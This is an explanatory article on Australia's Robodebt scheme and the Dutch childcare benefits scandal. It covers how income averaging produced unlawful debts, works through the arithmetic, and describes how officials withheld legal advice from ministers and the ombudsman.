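# Robodebt and the Dutch Childcare Benefits Scandal as Warnings About Automated Government Decisions

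## The two schemes and the kinds of automated decision they used

Robodebt is the popular name for a programme through which the Australian government claimed back welfare payments between 2015 and 2019. The Department of Human Services (DHS) compared the earnings people had reported to it with figures from the tax office, and demanded money where the two disagreed and the person could not explain why. DHS calculated many of these debts by a method the law did not allow. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026), the Federal Court judge who approved the final compensation settlement, put the unlawful claims at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The programme had several official names, which Services Australia's staff guide, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt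 Scheme*, traces from a pilot in early 2015 to late 2019.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal concerns payments that help parents with childcare costs. For years Toeslagen, the division of the Dutch tax authority that pays and reclaims benefits, treated parents with gaps in their paperwork as fraudsters, stopped their payments and reclaimed whole years of benefit. A parliamentary committee investigated in 2020, and its report, *Unprecedented injustice* (House of Representatives of the States General, 2020), holds the administration, the legislature and the courts jointly responsible for breaches of basic principles of the rule of law.

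Both schemes used computers, in different ways, but people did much of the work. DHS officers handled Robodebt's first 100,000 cases after the pilot. In the Netherlands, computers scored individual applications, while the tax authority's anti-fraud team, the CAF, pursued childcare agencies and all their clients as groups.

### How the benefits create debts

Both countries pay income-tested benefits, which shrink as the recipient's income rises, so each agency has to know what recipients earn. If it bases a payment on an income figure that turns out to be too low, it overpays, and the recipient owes the excess.

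Australia calculates by the fortnight. One example is JobSeeker Payment, the main unemployment benefit, whose rates are in Services Australia's *How your income changes your payment*. A single person without children can earn A$150 in a fortnight and still receive the full payment. Each dollar from there to A$256 reduces the payment by 50 cents, and each dollar above that reduces it by 60 cents. Somebody who earns A$300 should therefore receive A$79.40 less than the full payment (A$53 for the middle band and A$26.40 for the top one), leaving aside any credits saved from fortnights with lower earnings. If that person reports only A$100, the agency pays the full amount and A$79.40 becomes a debt. The agency calculates each fortnight separately, so a yearly total cannot by itself show in which fortnight, if any, it paid too much. Robodebt estimated the fortnightly figures by income averaging,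 which spreads the yearly total evenly over the fortnights regardless of what the person earned in each.

Dutch childcare benefit depends on the parents' means and childcare costs, which nobody knows for certain until the year is over. Toeslagen therefore pays advances based on an estimate, sets the final amount later and claims back any overpayment. A parent who gets a pay rise in the summer can owe money without having done anything wrong. Until 2011, according to the House of Representatives of the States General, poor computer systems meant that Toeslagen checked some claims as long as five years after awarding them.

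Paying benefits in advance routinely produced debts, which made abnormal debts hard to notice. Tamara van Ark, who became the state secretary responsible for childcare in October 2017, noticed that Toeslagen was reclaiming a great deal of money, some of it in large sums, but assumed this was a normal result of paying in advance. Much of it came from the all-or-nothing rule, under which Toeslagen reclaimed a whole year's benefit when a parent had failed to prove or pay a small part of the costs. Marseille, a law professor, told the committee that under a proportionate rule, a parent who received €10,000 in benefit and could not account for a tenth of the required personal contribution would have repaid €1,000 instead of the full €10,000.

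### Who has to act before a decision takes effect

The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from a Senate committee's inquiry into artificial intelligence, lists five ways governments use computers in decisions: to make the final decision, make an interim one, recommend an outcome to an official, guide the official through facts and law, or do part of the fact-finding. A definition covering all five would include almost any modern benefits office. The term *automated decision* is more useful if it means a decision, or a step that settles one, that a computer system makes without an official judging the individual case. Systems that fit this narrower definition still differ in who has to act before the outcome is binding.

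Sometimes a computer makes the whole decision. Australians on benefits report their fortnightly earnings online or by automated telephone line, and software sets the payment for that fortnight. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a paper by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues on the staff of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, notes that these earnings are recent, that people know to keep their records, and that most users are in current contact with the agency. The software only has to do the arithmetic. This arrangement fails where the law calls for judgement. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* describes a mostly automated system that for over two years wrongly stopped people's payments, because nobody had updated it when a 2022 law gave officials more discretion over such decisions.

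In Robodebt's Online Compliance Intervention (OCI), the system that raised most of its early debts, decisions were by contrast automatic unless the person objected. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman (Glenn, 2017), describes the process at its launch in July 2016. The OCI sent a letter about the mismatch and gave the person 21 days to confirm or correct the figures online. If the person had not responded after 14 days, it sent a reminder. If the reminder's deadline also passed without a response, the OCI averaged the tax office's figure over the period of employment, calculated a debt and issued the notice, and ordinary debt recovery began. A compliance officer stepped in only if the person had replied and the software could not accept the evidence.

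So it mattered a great deal when people did not reply. In the 2015 pilot, only 40 per cent of people got in touch after the first letter. A person who does not reply may well agree with the figures, but may also never have received the letter. Meers and colleagues found that this happened to many of the people the OCI wrote to, who had left the benefit system years before and had no reason to tell the agency when they moved house.

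The Dutch scheme used *risk selection*, in which a rule or model chooses which cases officials examine. After a much-publicised fraud in 2013, Toeslagen began to check more applications before paying, and its risk classification model picked out those that looked suspect. Officials then examined these by hand and could ask the applicant for more documents before deciding, so a high score alone did not take away anyone's benefit.

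DHS had worked similarly before Robodebt. According to Glenn, its data matching found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, a risk matrix selected the most serious 20,000 or so, and compliance officers investigated those. Under the OCI, the computer made the decision instead of an official, unless the person objected.

An official at the end of the process protects people only if that official carries out *human review*, which means examining an individual case with the information, time and authority to change the outcome. Officials at Toeslagen had little of that authority. In 2004 the Dutch cabinet rejected a hardship clause that would have let them depart from the standard rules in extreme cases. The House of Representatives of the States General paraphrases the cabinet as arguing that Toeslagen had so many benefits to pay that it should operate like a machine. An official who applied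 the all-or-nothing rule to a missing receipt was making a decision that a simple computer program could have made.

The technology also differed. Robodebt ran on fixed rules that people had written in advance. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the official inquiry's description of the automation as "extremely rigid", unable to do anything but the defined action for the data it received. The Dutch model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, using several dozen indicators, so nobody had written out its scoring in full. Only the Dutch model used machine learning, and neither system used the large language models that now read documents, write text and carry out tasks. *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures* (Bushell-Embling, 2023) quotes the AI researcher Anton van den Hengel, who objected to blaming Robodebt on AI at all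 and described it as ordinary human decision-making applied at scale. He is right about the technology, but the scale came from the automation.

### The ordinary safeguards

Neither country lacked protection against official error. Both had the usual set of safeguards, most of them much older than computers.

Two requirements apply before an agency demands anything. It needs *legal authority*, meaning that a statute must permit it to take the money. The Australian government eventually conceded that it had no such authority for debts based solely on income averaging. The agency also has a *duty to prove the debt*, because it is making the claim. When a person had no payslips, DHS officers used to write to employers for payroll records. Under the OCI, they stopped doing this, and people had to find the records themselves, for periods up to six years back, even though some of their employers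 had since closed.

A decision should come with reasons. According to Glenn, the agency must set out the facts it found and the points a person would have to address to challenge them, whether or not a computer made the decision. At first, OCI letters did not even include a telephone number for the compliance team.

A person who disagrees with a decision can ask for *internal review*, in which the same agency reconsiders the case. Glenn reports the case of a woman he calls Ms C, who had studied and worked for several casual employers in 2013. The OCI calculated her debt as A$4,386.09. She asked for a reassessment on 2 November 2016. Five weeks later, while her request was still pending, a debt collection agency demanded immediate payment of the full sum. In January an officer reassessed her case by hand and reduced the debt to A$507.55.

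People can appeal outside the agency to a *tribunal or court*. In Australia, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal could re-examine the facts and substitute its own decision, and questions of law could go on to the Federal Court. Dutch appeals ended at the Council of State, the highest administrative court for benefit cases. But a tribunal ruling settles one person's case, and an agency can carry on as before with everybody else. Beach notes that the Australian government kept Robodebt going despite numerous tribunal decisions that rejected averaging.

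An *ombudsman* is an independent official who investigates complaints about public bodies, can look for patterns across many cases, and makes recommendations that the agency is free to decline. The Australian ombudsman's office monitored Robodebt almost from the OCI's launch. By September 2019 it had produced two reports and twelve recommendations, and complaints were still coming in (Manthorpe, 2019, *Inquiry into Centrelink's compliance program*).

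Last, a *minister* answers to parliament for what the department does and can order it to stop. How well this works depends on the information the minister and parliament receive. The Dutch House of Representatives complained that the government had repeatedly given it incomplete, inaccurate or late information about childcare benefit, and found that ministers had also been poorly informed.

Internal review, tribunals and the ombudsman mostly act only after somebody complains, and they developed when administration was slower. According to Meers and colleagues, the OCI sent about 20,000 letters a week. DHS officers had previously investigated about that many cases a year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry that the next Australian government set up, concluded that the lawyers, the tribunal, the ombudsman and the information commissioner either did not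 or could not stop the scheme.

### The two schemes side by side

The dates in the table come from the Dutch parliamentary committee, Glenn, Beach and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission.

| Date | Australia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | | Two laws create childcare benefit and the common rules for paying and reclaiming benefits, without a hardship clause |
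| 2009 | | Toeslagen adopts the all-or-nothing rule |
| Summer 2013 | | The tax authority sets up the CAF |
| February–March 2015 | The social services minister lets DHS develop the scheme (20 February); a cabinet committee approves it (25 March) | |
| July 2015–July 2016 | DHS officers apply the new method by hand, then the OCI begins to replace them | |
| April and August 2017 | The ombudsman reports on the OCI (April) | The ombudsman reports on CAF 11, the best-known group investigation (August) |
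| October–November 2019 | The government stops raising debts on averaging alone (November) | The Council of State ends the all-or-nothing rule (23 October) |
| 17 December 2020 | | The parliamentary committee publishes *Unprecedented injustice* |
| 11 June 2021 | The Federal Court approves a first settlement of about A$112 million | |
| 7 July 2023 | The Royal Commission's report appears | |
| 23 June 2026 | The Federal Court approves a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million | |

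The all-or-nothing rule lasted ten years and Robodebt a little over four, yet they ended within weeks of each other. Each had continued for more than two years after a critical report from a national ombudsman. For the people affected, what matters is the *correction time*, the time from the wrong decision to its reversal in their own case, and in both countries this extended well past 2019. The Dutch committee wrote in December 2020 that the state had apologised but had not yet put things right.

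## How Robodebt calculated debts

Before Robodebt, DHS treated a mismatch with the tax office's records as a reason to investigate. Under Robodebt, it treated the tax office's yearly income figure as enough to establish a debt unless the recipient could supply better evidence.

### From tax record to debt notice

According to Glenn, DHS sent the tax office about 80 million identities (names, birth dates and past addresses) and received about six million matches. Its software ignored trivial differences, such as an employer's name with and without "Pty Ltd", and weighed the rest by the size of the gap in earnings and the time the person had spent on benefits. That left the roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year. The tax office left DHS to convert yearly wages into fortnightly ones. In a news report carried by the AI Incident Database, Robert Ravanello, a deputy tax commissioner, said that questions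 about the conversion were better put to DHS.

A mismatch could have an innocent cause. If somebody reported wages from "Maccas" while the tax office held them under McDonald's, the OCI could count the same wages twice. Under the old system, an officer could resolve the mismatch by talking to the person or searching the business register.

Under the OCI, DHS wrote to each person selected and asked them to go online and "confirm" their income. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reprints much of the inquiry's overview, DHS staff had taken advice on "behavioural insights" and deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letter so that people would have to reply online.

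People who did go online saw the employer's name, the dates of employment and the total pay. They could enter their earnings for each fortnight, but many did not realise this or see why it mattered. Glenn describes a casual security guard, Mr S, who claimed benefits only when he had no shifts. He saw that the total for 2011–12 was correct and accepted it. The OCI then spread the total over his whole period of employment and calculated a debt of A$3,777.43. The debt fell to zero after he gave DHS more detail.

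Averaging affected more people than those who ignored the letter. The OCI also averaged income when somebody confirmed the yearly figure. If somebody entered earnings for only some fortnights, it spread the remainder over the others. If the software flagged an answer as implausible and the person could not verify it, the OCI reverted to the tax office's figure. It left out only fortnights for which DHS had already verified the income. According to DHS's own figures, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those subject to the OCI, had debts based on averaging by 27 January 2017.

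The OCI added a 10 per cent recovery fee to many of these debts. The law allowed the fee if a person had failed to provide information about their income, or had knowingly or recklessly given false information, and had no reasonable excuse. The OCI charged it automatically to anyone who did not reply. It asked those who did reply whether personal factors had affected their ability to declare their income correctly, and charged the fee if they answered no. People who believed they had declared everything correctly would naturally answer no, and the OCI asked the question before telling them they had a debt. The Royal Commission objected that the fee presupposed a breach of the reporting rules, and that averaging was not evidence of one.

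The OCI then sent the debt notice, and recovery began. DHS took instalments out of the benefits of people who still received them and expected everyone else to agree a repayment plan. It could also seize tax refunds and, as Beach adds, take money from bank accounts. The system also referred debts to collectors automatically. A woman whom Glenn calls Ms G received her notice a few days before giving birth, and her baby was then ill in hospital. She emailed DHS on 14 November 2016 to ask for an explanation. An officer tried once to reach her and failed, and on 2 December the system passed her debt of A$2,914.20 to a collection agency because she had not arranged to pay. After she found her payslips, an officer reduced the debt to A$610.07.

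DHS fixed parts of this process in early 2017. It began sending the first letter by registered post, printed the telephone number on it, allowed 28 days from receipt and let people enter figures from bank statements. It also sent more of the complicated cases to officers and stopped automatically charging the fee to people who replied. Services Australia's staff guide, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, lists the later versions as Employment Income Confirmation and Check and Update Past Income. Averaging remained the fallback until November 2019.

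### Who had to find the evidence

Before July 2015, compliance officers could use statutory powers to demand payslips from recipients and payroll records from employers. They could average a yearly figure only after trying "every possible means" of finding the recipient's actual earnings. The DHS guideline that Glenn quotes also warned that averaging over twelve months would give the wrong result for somebody who had worked only part of the year and should have received the full rate for the rest.

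Officers handled Robodebt's first 100,000 cases by hand. They had stopped writing to employers, and if a recipient did not answer, they averaged the recipient's income. DHS had therefore moved the burden of proof to recipients a year before it automated the work.

Recipients had none of DHS's powers. DHS had told them on its website to keep payslips for six months, and the tax office requires people with simple affairs to keep records for two years, but under the OCI, DHS asked about jobs from as early as 2010. Some people were on bad terms with their former employer or did not want to reveal that they had been on benefits. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, conclude that the debts were in effect impossible to contest for many people without payslips.

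Glenn's case of Ms H shows how badly this could go wrong. The tax office's data showed her working for one business throughout 2010–11. She had left in November 2010, when she moved house, and had told DHS so when she claimed benefits. The OCI averaged her pay over the whole year and calculated a debt of A$5,874.53. She tried to get payslips, but the business had changed hands several times. DHS staff told her that without them there was nothing she could do, and that contacting the employer was her responsibility. Yet DHS's own file showed that its staff had contacted the business on 6 December 2010 and confirmed that she had stopped working there on 26 November. An officer reduced the debt to zero in January 2017, more than six weeks after a collection agency had demanded the full amount.

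The National Anti-Corruption Commission reproduces an email of 4 January 2017 in which Karen Harfield, the manager in charge of the OCI, passed on a defence of income averaging drafted by specialist staff. They wrote that since at least 1981 the agency had averaged income when it lacked details, and that its only options were to ignore the yearly figure or apply it as best it could. They also said DHS averaged only when a customer "chooses not to engage".

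Some of this was true, since averaging was an old practice. But DHS could also have asked the employer, as the same email acknowledged it used to do. Averaging also affected people who did engage, including Mr S and Ms D, who had both replied. Ms D had three casual jobs and had kept payslips and a diary of her hours, but could not work out how to enter them. She asked online for a reassessment and, by her account, received a text message at two the next morning confirming the decision. An officer later used her payslips to cut the debt from A$2,203.24 to A$332.21.

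### A worked example

A simplified benefit rule makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose that the maximum payment is A$500 a fortnight, that the first A$150 of earnings does not affect it, and that each further dollar reduces it by 60 cents. The payment then reaches zero when somebody earns about A$983. (The real rules have two reduction rates, and credits that carry over between fortnights.)

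A student might earn nothing from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and then start a job in January that pays A$1,600 a fortnight. She reports everything correctly. She is entitled to A$500 in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, so she receives A$6,500.

The student's employer reports wages of A$20,800 for the year. Averaging turns this into A$800 in each of 26 fortnights. That is A$650 over the free amount, so her payment falls by 60 per cent of the excess, or A$390, to A$110 a fortnight. Over 26 fortnights, this totals A$2,860. She has received A$6,500, so she appears to owe A$3,640, although she owes nothing. The recovery fee would add another A$364.

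This calculation lowers her false debt by crediting her with A$110 for each fortnight in which she worked and received no benefit. If the agency looked only at the fortnights in which it had paid her, the false debt would be 13 times A$390, or A$5,070.

The result depended on the employment dates, because the OCI averaged income over the period that the employer had reported to the tax office. If the student's employer had reported that she started in January, the OCI would have assigned A$1,600 to each of the last 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more specific than the tax year, which was enough for calculating tax. Even when an employer gave dates, the averages could be wrong. Glenn gives the example of a student who works for two weeks in each holiday, but whose employer reports one continuous job from the first day to the last.

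Professor Whiteford, who analysed government data for the Royal Commission, reports in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that almost nobody with earnings had completely stable earnings, and that many people received benefits for only part of a year. He adds in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging works especially badly for students because their academic year does not match the tax year.

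### Why averaging can also understate a debt

Averaging does not always disadvantage the recipient. The table shows the results of the same simplified rule for three people who each earn one amount for 13 fortnights and a different amount for the other 13.

| Earnings per fortnight | Correct entitlement for the year | Entitlement after averaging | Effect of averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$0 or A$1,600 | A$6,500 | A$2,860 | Overstates the debt by A$3,640 |
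| A$0 or A$300 | A$11,830 | A$13,000 | Understates the debt by A$1,170 |
| A$200 or A$600 | A$9,100 | A$9,100 | None |

Someone who earns nothing one fortnight and A$300 the next should receive A$500 and then A$410. Their average income is A$150 a fortnight, which equals the free amount, so averaging gives an entitlement of A$500 every fortnight. If they had hidden all their earnings and collected A$13,000, they would owe A$1,170, but averaging would show no debt.

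Averaging can make a person's entitlement look too high or too low, depending on two thresholds in the benefit rule. The first A$150 earned in a fortnight does not reduce the payment, but a person with no earnings in a fortnight cannot use this allowance. Averaging moves earnings into that fortnight, where the allowance applies to them, so the apparent entitlement is too high. The payment reaches zero at A$983, and earnings above that cannot reduce it further. Averaging moves some of those earnings into fortnights where they can reduce the payment, so the apparent entitlement is too low. If earnings in every fortnight are between the two thresholds, as with A$200 and A$600, each dollar reduces the payment by 60 cents, whichever fortnight it is counted in, so averaging does not change the total entitlement.

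Both effects occur in the student's case. She gains A$1,170 from the allowances she could not have used, and loses A$4,810 because her high earnings from January to June count against the months when she had none. The difference is the false debt of A$3,640.

The way DHS chose its cases probably made overstated debts more common than understated ones. People who left benefits for a full-time job had no reason to report their new wages to DHS, so the data match would show a large gap for the people whose debts averaging overstated most. But nobody measured this, and DHS told Glenn that it had not modelled how many debts would be too high or too low. In five of the cases he investigated, the OCI had calculated debts totalling A$16,211.04, which reassessment reduced to A$1,209.79. These cases cannot show which error was more common, because people whose debts are too low do not complain to the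 ombudsman.

### How many debts were wrong

DHS expected to carry out approximately 783,000 interventions in 2016–17, nearly forty times as many as its officers used to investigate in a year. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, the government planned 866,857 reviews of older cases that officers had passed over, covering the three tax years from 2010 to 2013, and expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion from them. The Royal Commission thought this reasoning was faulty because officers had already checked the 20,000 or so most suspicious files from each of those years and had probably found most of the money. DHS's own risk scoring had ranked the remaining files lower.

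In early 2017, public argument about the OCI's accuracy centred on the roughly 20 per cent of letter recipients who turned out, after giving an explanation, to have no debt. Critics called this the system's error rate. Glenn rejected that description because these people had answered a question about a discrepancy, which he thought an agency that pays out public money could reasonably ask. He also pointed out that the old manual process had produced similar figures, from about 17 per cent in 2007–08 to 25.5 per cent in 2009–10.

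He was right that the figure did not measure wrong debts, but it did not show that the remaining 80 per cent were right either. It left out everyone who never saw the letter and received an averaged debt, and people like Ms D, who owed something but far less than the OCI had calculated. Finding the error rate would require recalculating a sample of finished debts from payslips. Glenn suggested that DHS test such a sample, including people who had not replied.

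The comparison with the manual process is also weaker than it looks. Officers used to close a case after seeing payroll records, whereas under the OCI a case closed without a debt only if the recipient explained the discrepancy. Because the OCI was working through less suspicious files, more of its cases should have ended without a debt. DHS's 2015 pilot supports this expectation, since about 23 per cent of interventions in the targeted risk categories produced no debt, against about 30 per cent overall. The share of cases without a debt nevertheless stayed near 20 per cent as DHS moved on to weaker cases, which may mean that the OCI was raising debts where an officer would have found none.

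Glenn nevertheless said he was satisfied that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". In this narrow sense, the OCI's calculation in the worked example would be accurate, yet it would still charge the student A$3,640 that she did not owe. Ministers went on to cite his report as proof that the scheme was sound, but later inquiries found that officials had misled his office about the scheme's legal basis.

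### The money and the harm

By Beach's final totals, DHS unlawfully claimed A$1.763 billion, or roughly A$4,100 per person, and collected A$751 million, or about A$2,000 for each person who paid. These totals cover all debts without a proper legal basis, including those of some recipients who had in fact been overpaid, so they don't measure how much DHS overcharged people. The government eventually cancelled or refunded every debt based even partly on averaging, and no inquiry has established how much of the total people actually owed.

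Disputing a debt could be slow and distressing. A woman in Glenn's report, Ms M, had at least eight contacts with the agency in three months over a debt of A$533.33 and was still waiting for a review. Ms C, whose debt fell by almost 90% on reassessment, emailed the social services minister on 4 January 2017. She had missed shifts because of the hours she spent on the phone to the agency, had lost her job because of the stress, and was having suicidal thoughts. DHS does not appear to have treated her email as a complaint. It had excluded people it classed as vulnerable from the automated process, but it identified them by markers already on their files, and Ms C had none. Glenn observed that pursuing a debt could itself make someone vulnerable.

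The Royal Commission found that Robodebt "made many people feel like criminals", and that some undoubtedly paid money they did not owe because they could not disprove the debt. Around Christmas 2016, newspapers and broadcasters were already reporting on families who could not pay, and on a young man who had taken his own life. Beach wrote in 2026 that many deaths connected to a Robodebt have been documented. The settlement he approved includes people who developed a psychiatric illness because of such a death.

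## Why warnings did not stop Robodebt

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy and law, advised against Robodebt's method before the scheme existed. Over the next five years, frontline staff, welfare groups, tribunal members and outside lawyers objected too. Most of the evidence about what happened to these warnings comes from the Royal Commission, whose findings the Attorney-General's Department condensed in its *Summary of the report*, and from the National Anti-Corruption Commission's 2026 report.

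### The 2014 advice and the Cabinet proposal

The idea came from DHS's Customer Compliance Branch, whose managers were under pressure to check more people. In a June 2014 minute, staff there wrote that legislation was "not a barrier" and cited a section of the Social Security Act that allows a form of averaging in specific circumstances. The Royal Commission called this a complete misunderstanding of the section. An official may average a yearly income total only if other evidence shows that the result is representative, for instance if the recipient confirms that they earned a regular wage.

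DHS described the plan to DSS in October 2014, at informal meetings where nobody took minutes. DSS officials disliked it and asked their own lawyers, who replied in late 2014 that a debt calculated this way "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Meanwhile, in DHS's trial of the method, just over 95 per cent of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts calculated by hand. DHS still went ahead, and by December it was circulating drafts of a Cabinet proposal.

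The Royal Commission found no evidence that DSS gave DHS the legal advice at the time, according to the Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Government rules required departments to share advice that mattered to another department. But DSS normally shared its advice only when asked, for fear of losing legal privilege. The Royal Commission doubted this fear was justified, since the privilege belongs to the Commonwealth as a whole.

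DSS did pass on the substance in January 2015, when DHS was drafting a brief for Scott Morrison, the new social services minister and later prime minister. Mark Withnell, the DHS general manager in charge of the plan, sent DSS's list of objections to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". He removed every mention of averaging and of new legislation from the draft that DHS then produced. After more argument, DHS restored the legal point. James Cook University's *Justice for Robodebt* quotes the final version, known as the Executive Minute, in which DHS reported DSS's advice that "legislative change would also be needed to implement this initiative". Morrison signed it on 20 February, authorising the two departments to develop the plan.

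A minister now had the warning in writing, but officials left it out in the next round of drafting. According to the news site Crikey, Malisa Golightly, a DHS deputy secretary who has since died, told her counterpart at DSS that Morrison wanted a version that needed no new law, because it was difficult to get legislation through the Senate. On 25 March a Cabinet committee approved a proposal in which officials promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". They stated that no legislation was necessary and did not mention averaging, although DHS still intended to use it.

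The DSS lawyers had the right information but could not stop the plan, because their advice was not binding and officials decided who saw it. The Cabinet committee that could have stopped the plan did not have that information. The proposal was one of 51 from the social services portfolio in that budget, and the Royal Commission thought officials had developed it too quickly for such a large and complicated scheme. Officials were also under great pressure to find savings. The government budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion over the scheme's life, but the Royal Commission estimated that Robodebt saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million to run and wind up.

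### Staff and the people who complained

Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the branch that devised the scheme, had reservations in 2014 about proposing it untested, as Macdonald (2023) reports in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. In the 2015 pilot, far fewer people responded than DHS had assumed in its budget figures. Staff drafted a brief on the results for Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, but Withnell told them it would not go to her. The Royal Commission could think of two explanations. Either Campbell had heard the results and preferred not to have them in writing, or her staff were afraid to bring her bad news.

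Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw from the files that the new process no longer gathered the information needed to work out a debt. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk, then her directors. On 25 January 2017 she wrote to Campbell. That same day Campbell emailed staff to complain of misrepresentations in the media and to assure them that DHS had not changed the way it assessed income. The Royal Commission found that this assurance was false and that Campbell had not engaged with Taylor's concerns. Taylor could only report the problem to managers who were answerable for the promised savings.

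By then, news outlets were widely reporting the complaints. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, asked for the private files of recipients who had appeared in critical stories, according to his former media adviser, Rachelle Miller. The New Daily's *‘Shut this story down’* (2023) reports her evidence that some journalists received selected details from people's files to "correct the record". The Royal Commission called Tudge's use of recipients' information an abuse of power, because it discouraged criticism from people who depended on his department for their income. DHS answered other criticism with standard lines that nobody checked for accuracy.

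Tudge did make the system easier to use, and he had DHS add a manual step before the system averaged anyone's income. But when the head of the Australian Council of Social Service, the main welfare lobby, wrote to him, he dealt with her practical complaints and did nothing about averaging or the burden of proof. By July 2017 he knew of at least two suicides in which the families considered the scheme a factor. The Royal Commission accepted that he believed Cabinet's decision bound him, but pointed out that he could still have investigated the problems and taken them to a more senior minister. He had ample information and far more power than Taylor, but did not want to reconsider the scheme itself.

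Christian Porter, the social services minister, knew in early 2017 that the scheme averaged people's income. He assumed it was legal because Cabinet proposals normally go through legal checks, but he did not know what the scheme's proposal had said about averaging. The Royal Commission thought he should at least have asked his department for its legal advice.

### How officials misled the ombudsman

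On 6 January 2017, an acting head of DHS requested advice on whether averaging was lawful. DHS had never obtained such advice before. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports the evidence of Mark Gladman, a DHS lawyer who told a colleague four days later that the argument for averaging was "weak". DHS never completed the advice. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had stopped the work because she feared that the ombudsman, who was starting an investigation, would learn that the scheme was unlawful.

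According to the Royal Commission, the department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, also knew how weak the arguments were. She did not advise her superiors in writing to get an independent opinion, because she knew they did not want one. The office that coordinates the government's legal services asked DHS whether it had a significant legal issue to report, then dropped the matter after an unrecorded conversation with Musolino. The office had no power to demand a report, but the Royal Commission noted that the office could have asked her to confirm her answer by email, or asked DSS the same question.

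The ombudsman's staff met both departments on 16 January. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the Royal Commission's findings, all the DSS officials in the room knew of the 2014 advice and none mentioned it. Two days later, DSS asked one of the lawyers who had worked on that advice to reconsider the question. This time she wrote that DHS could use averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission concluded that she most likely knew this was wrong, and that the official who requested the advice had pressured her.

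On 19 February the ombudsman's office asked DSS for its legal advice on averaging. Staff drafted a reply with both pieces of advice attached, but Serena Wilson, a DSS deputy secretary, had the 2014 advice removed. But DHS had separately given the ombudsman's office the Executive Minute, which contained the sentence about legislation, and on 24 February the office asked DSS to explain it. DSS replied on 1 March with both pieces of advice. It falsely claimed that DHS had adjusted its plans in 2015 to meet DSS's concerns, that this had made new legislation unnecessary, and that the 2014 advice had been about a different proposal. DSS held back its 2014 instructions to its lawyers, which would have shown that the lawyers had considered the same proposal.

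By 1 March the ombudsman's office had two conflicting opinions and a minute that supported the first. It did not compel officials to explain the conflict or commission its own legal advice, though it could have done either. It gave great weight to a letter from Finn Pratt, the head of DSS, who wrote that the scheme was operating in line with the law. Pratt did not know about the 2014 advice and had made no inquiries before signing. DSS's deception had at first deprived the office of information, but from March the main problem was the office's unwillingness to use its powers.

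The National Anti-Corruption Commission summarises Glenn's April 2017 report as finding that the OCI complied with legislation. The Royal Commission criticised the report for failing to examine whether it did, and noted that the assurance of legality came from Pratt's letter, which Glenn printed as an appendix. Michael Keenan, who took over human services in December 2017, received a brief that credited the ombudsman with conclusions he had not reached. Keenan relied on the ombudsman, who had relied on Pratt. Pratt had in turn relied on the staff who were hiding the advice.

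The information commissioner, who enforces privacy law, also looked at the scheme's use of tax data. The office could have opened a full investigation but chose three narrow assessments, in which it could not compel anyone to produce documents.

### The tribunal decisions

On 8 March 2017, a week after DSS's misleading reply, Terry Carney, a law professor and member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. He told DHS to recalculate the recipient's debt from fortnightly salary records, which it had the power to obtain. DHS's lawyers found no grounds for appeal. The department accepted the ruling for that recipient only and continued to average other recipients' income.

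It could do so quietly because the tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions like Carney's. An appeal to the second tier would have made the cases public, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains. After another adverse decision, on 4 May 2018, DSS discontinued an appeal. A DHS lawyer had noted that the appeal would make the question of legality public and undermine the "whole approach" of the OCI.

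DHS did not tell other tribunal members about these rulings, or that it had chosen not to contest them. It then justified continuing the scheme on the grounds that not all members had adopted Carney's reasoning, though some of them were very unlikely to have known about it. The Royal Commission concluded that DHS had broken its duty to help the tribunal reach correct decisions.

*Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews and appeals at DHS, admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read Carney's ruling. Her branch had listed it, though, in a summary of cases that Musolino received by 18 May 2017. The tribunal had understood the problem and had full power over each debt that came before it, but no power over the scheme. DHS could have acted on the scheme but chose to treat each loss as an isolated case.

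Lawyers outside government were reaching the same view in public. Peter Hanks, a senior barrister, set out the case against averaging at a conference on 20 July 2017. A DHS lawyer emailed Musolino a summary while Hanks was still speaking, and she sent a version to Campbell that evening. Neither Musolino nor Campbell sought an outside opinion.

### The draft advice of 2018

Renée Leon replaced Campbell at DHS in September 2017 and had played no part in creating Robodebt. When she heard about one of Carney's decisions in early 2018, she asked Musolino, "Did we make an error?" Musolino said no. By Leon's account, she asked more than once whether the programme was lawful, and Musolino eventually cited a principle that officials may rely on the best evidence available at the time.

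The Royal Commission rejected the main legal defence of averaging, which was that the government could rely on a yearly income total when somebody had not supplied better evidence. That defence sounds reasonable when somebody has ignored several letters, but their failure to reply does not make the yearly total better evidence. The Commission said that evidence must be capable of supporting the decision, however little else is available.

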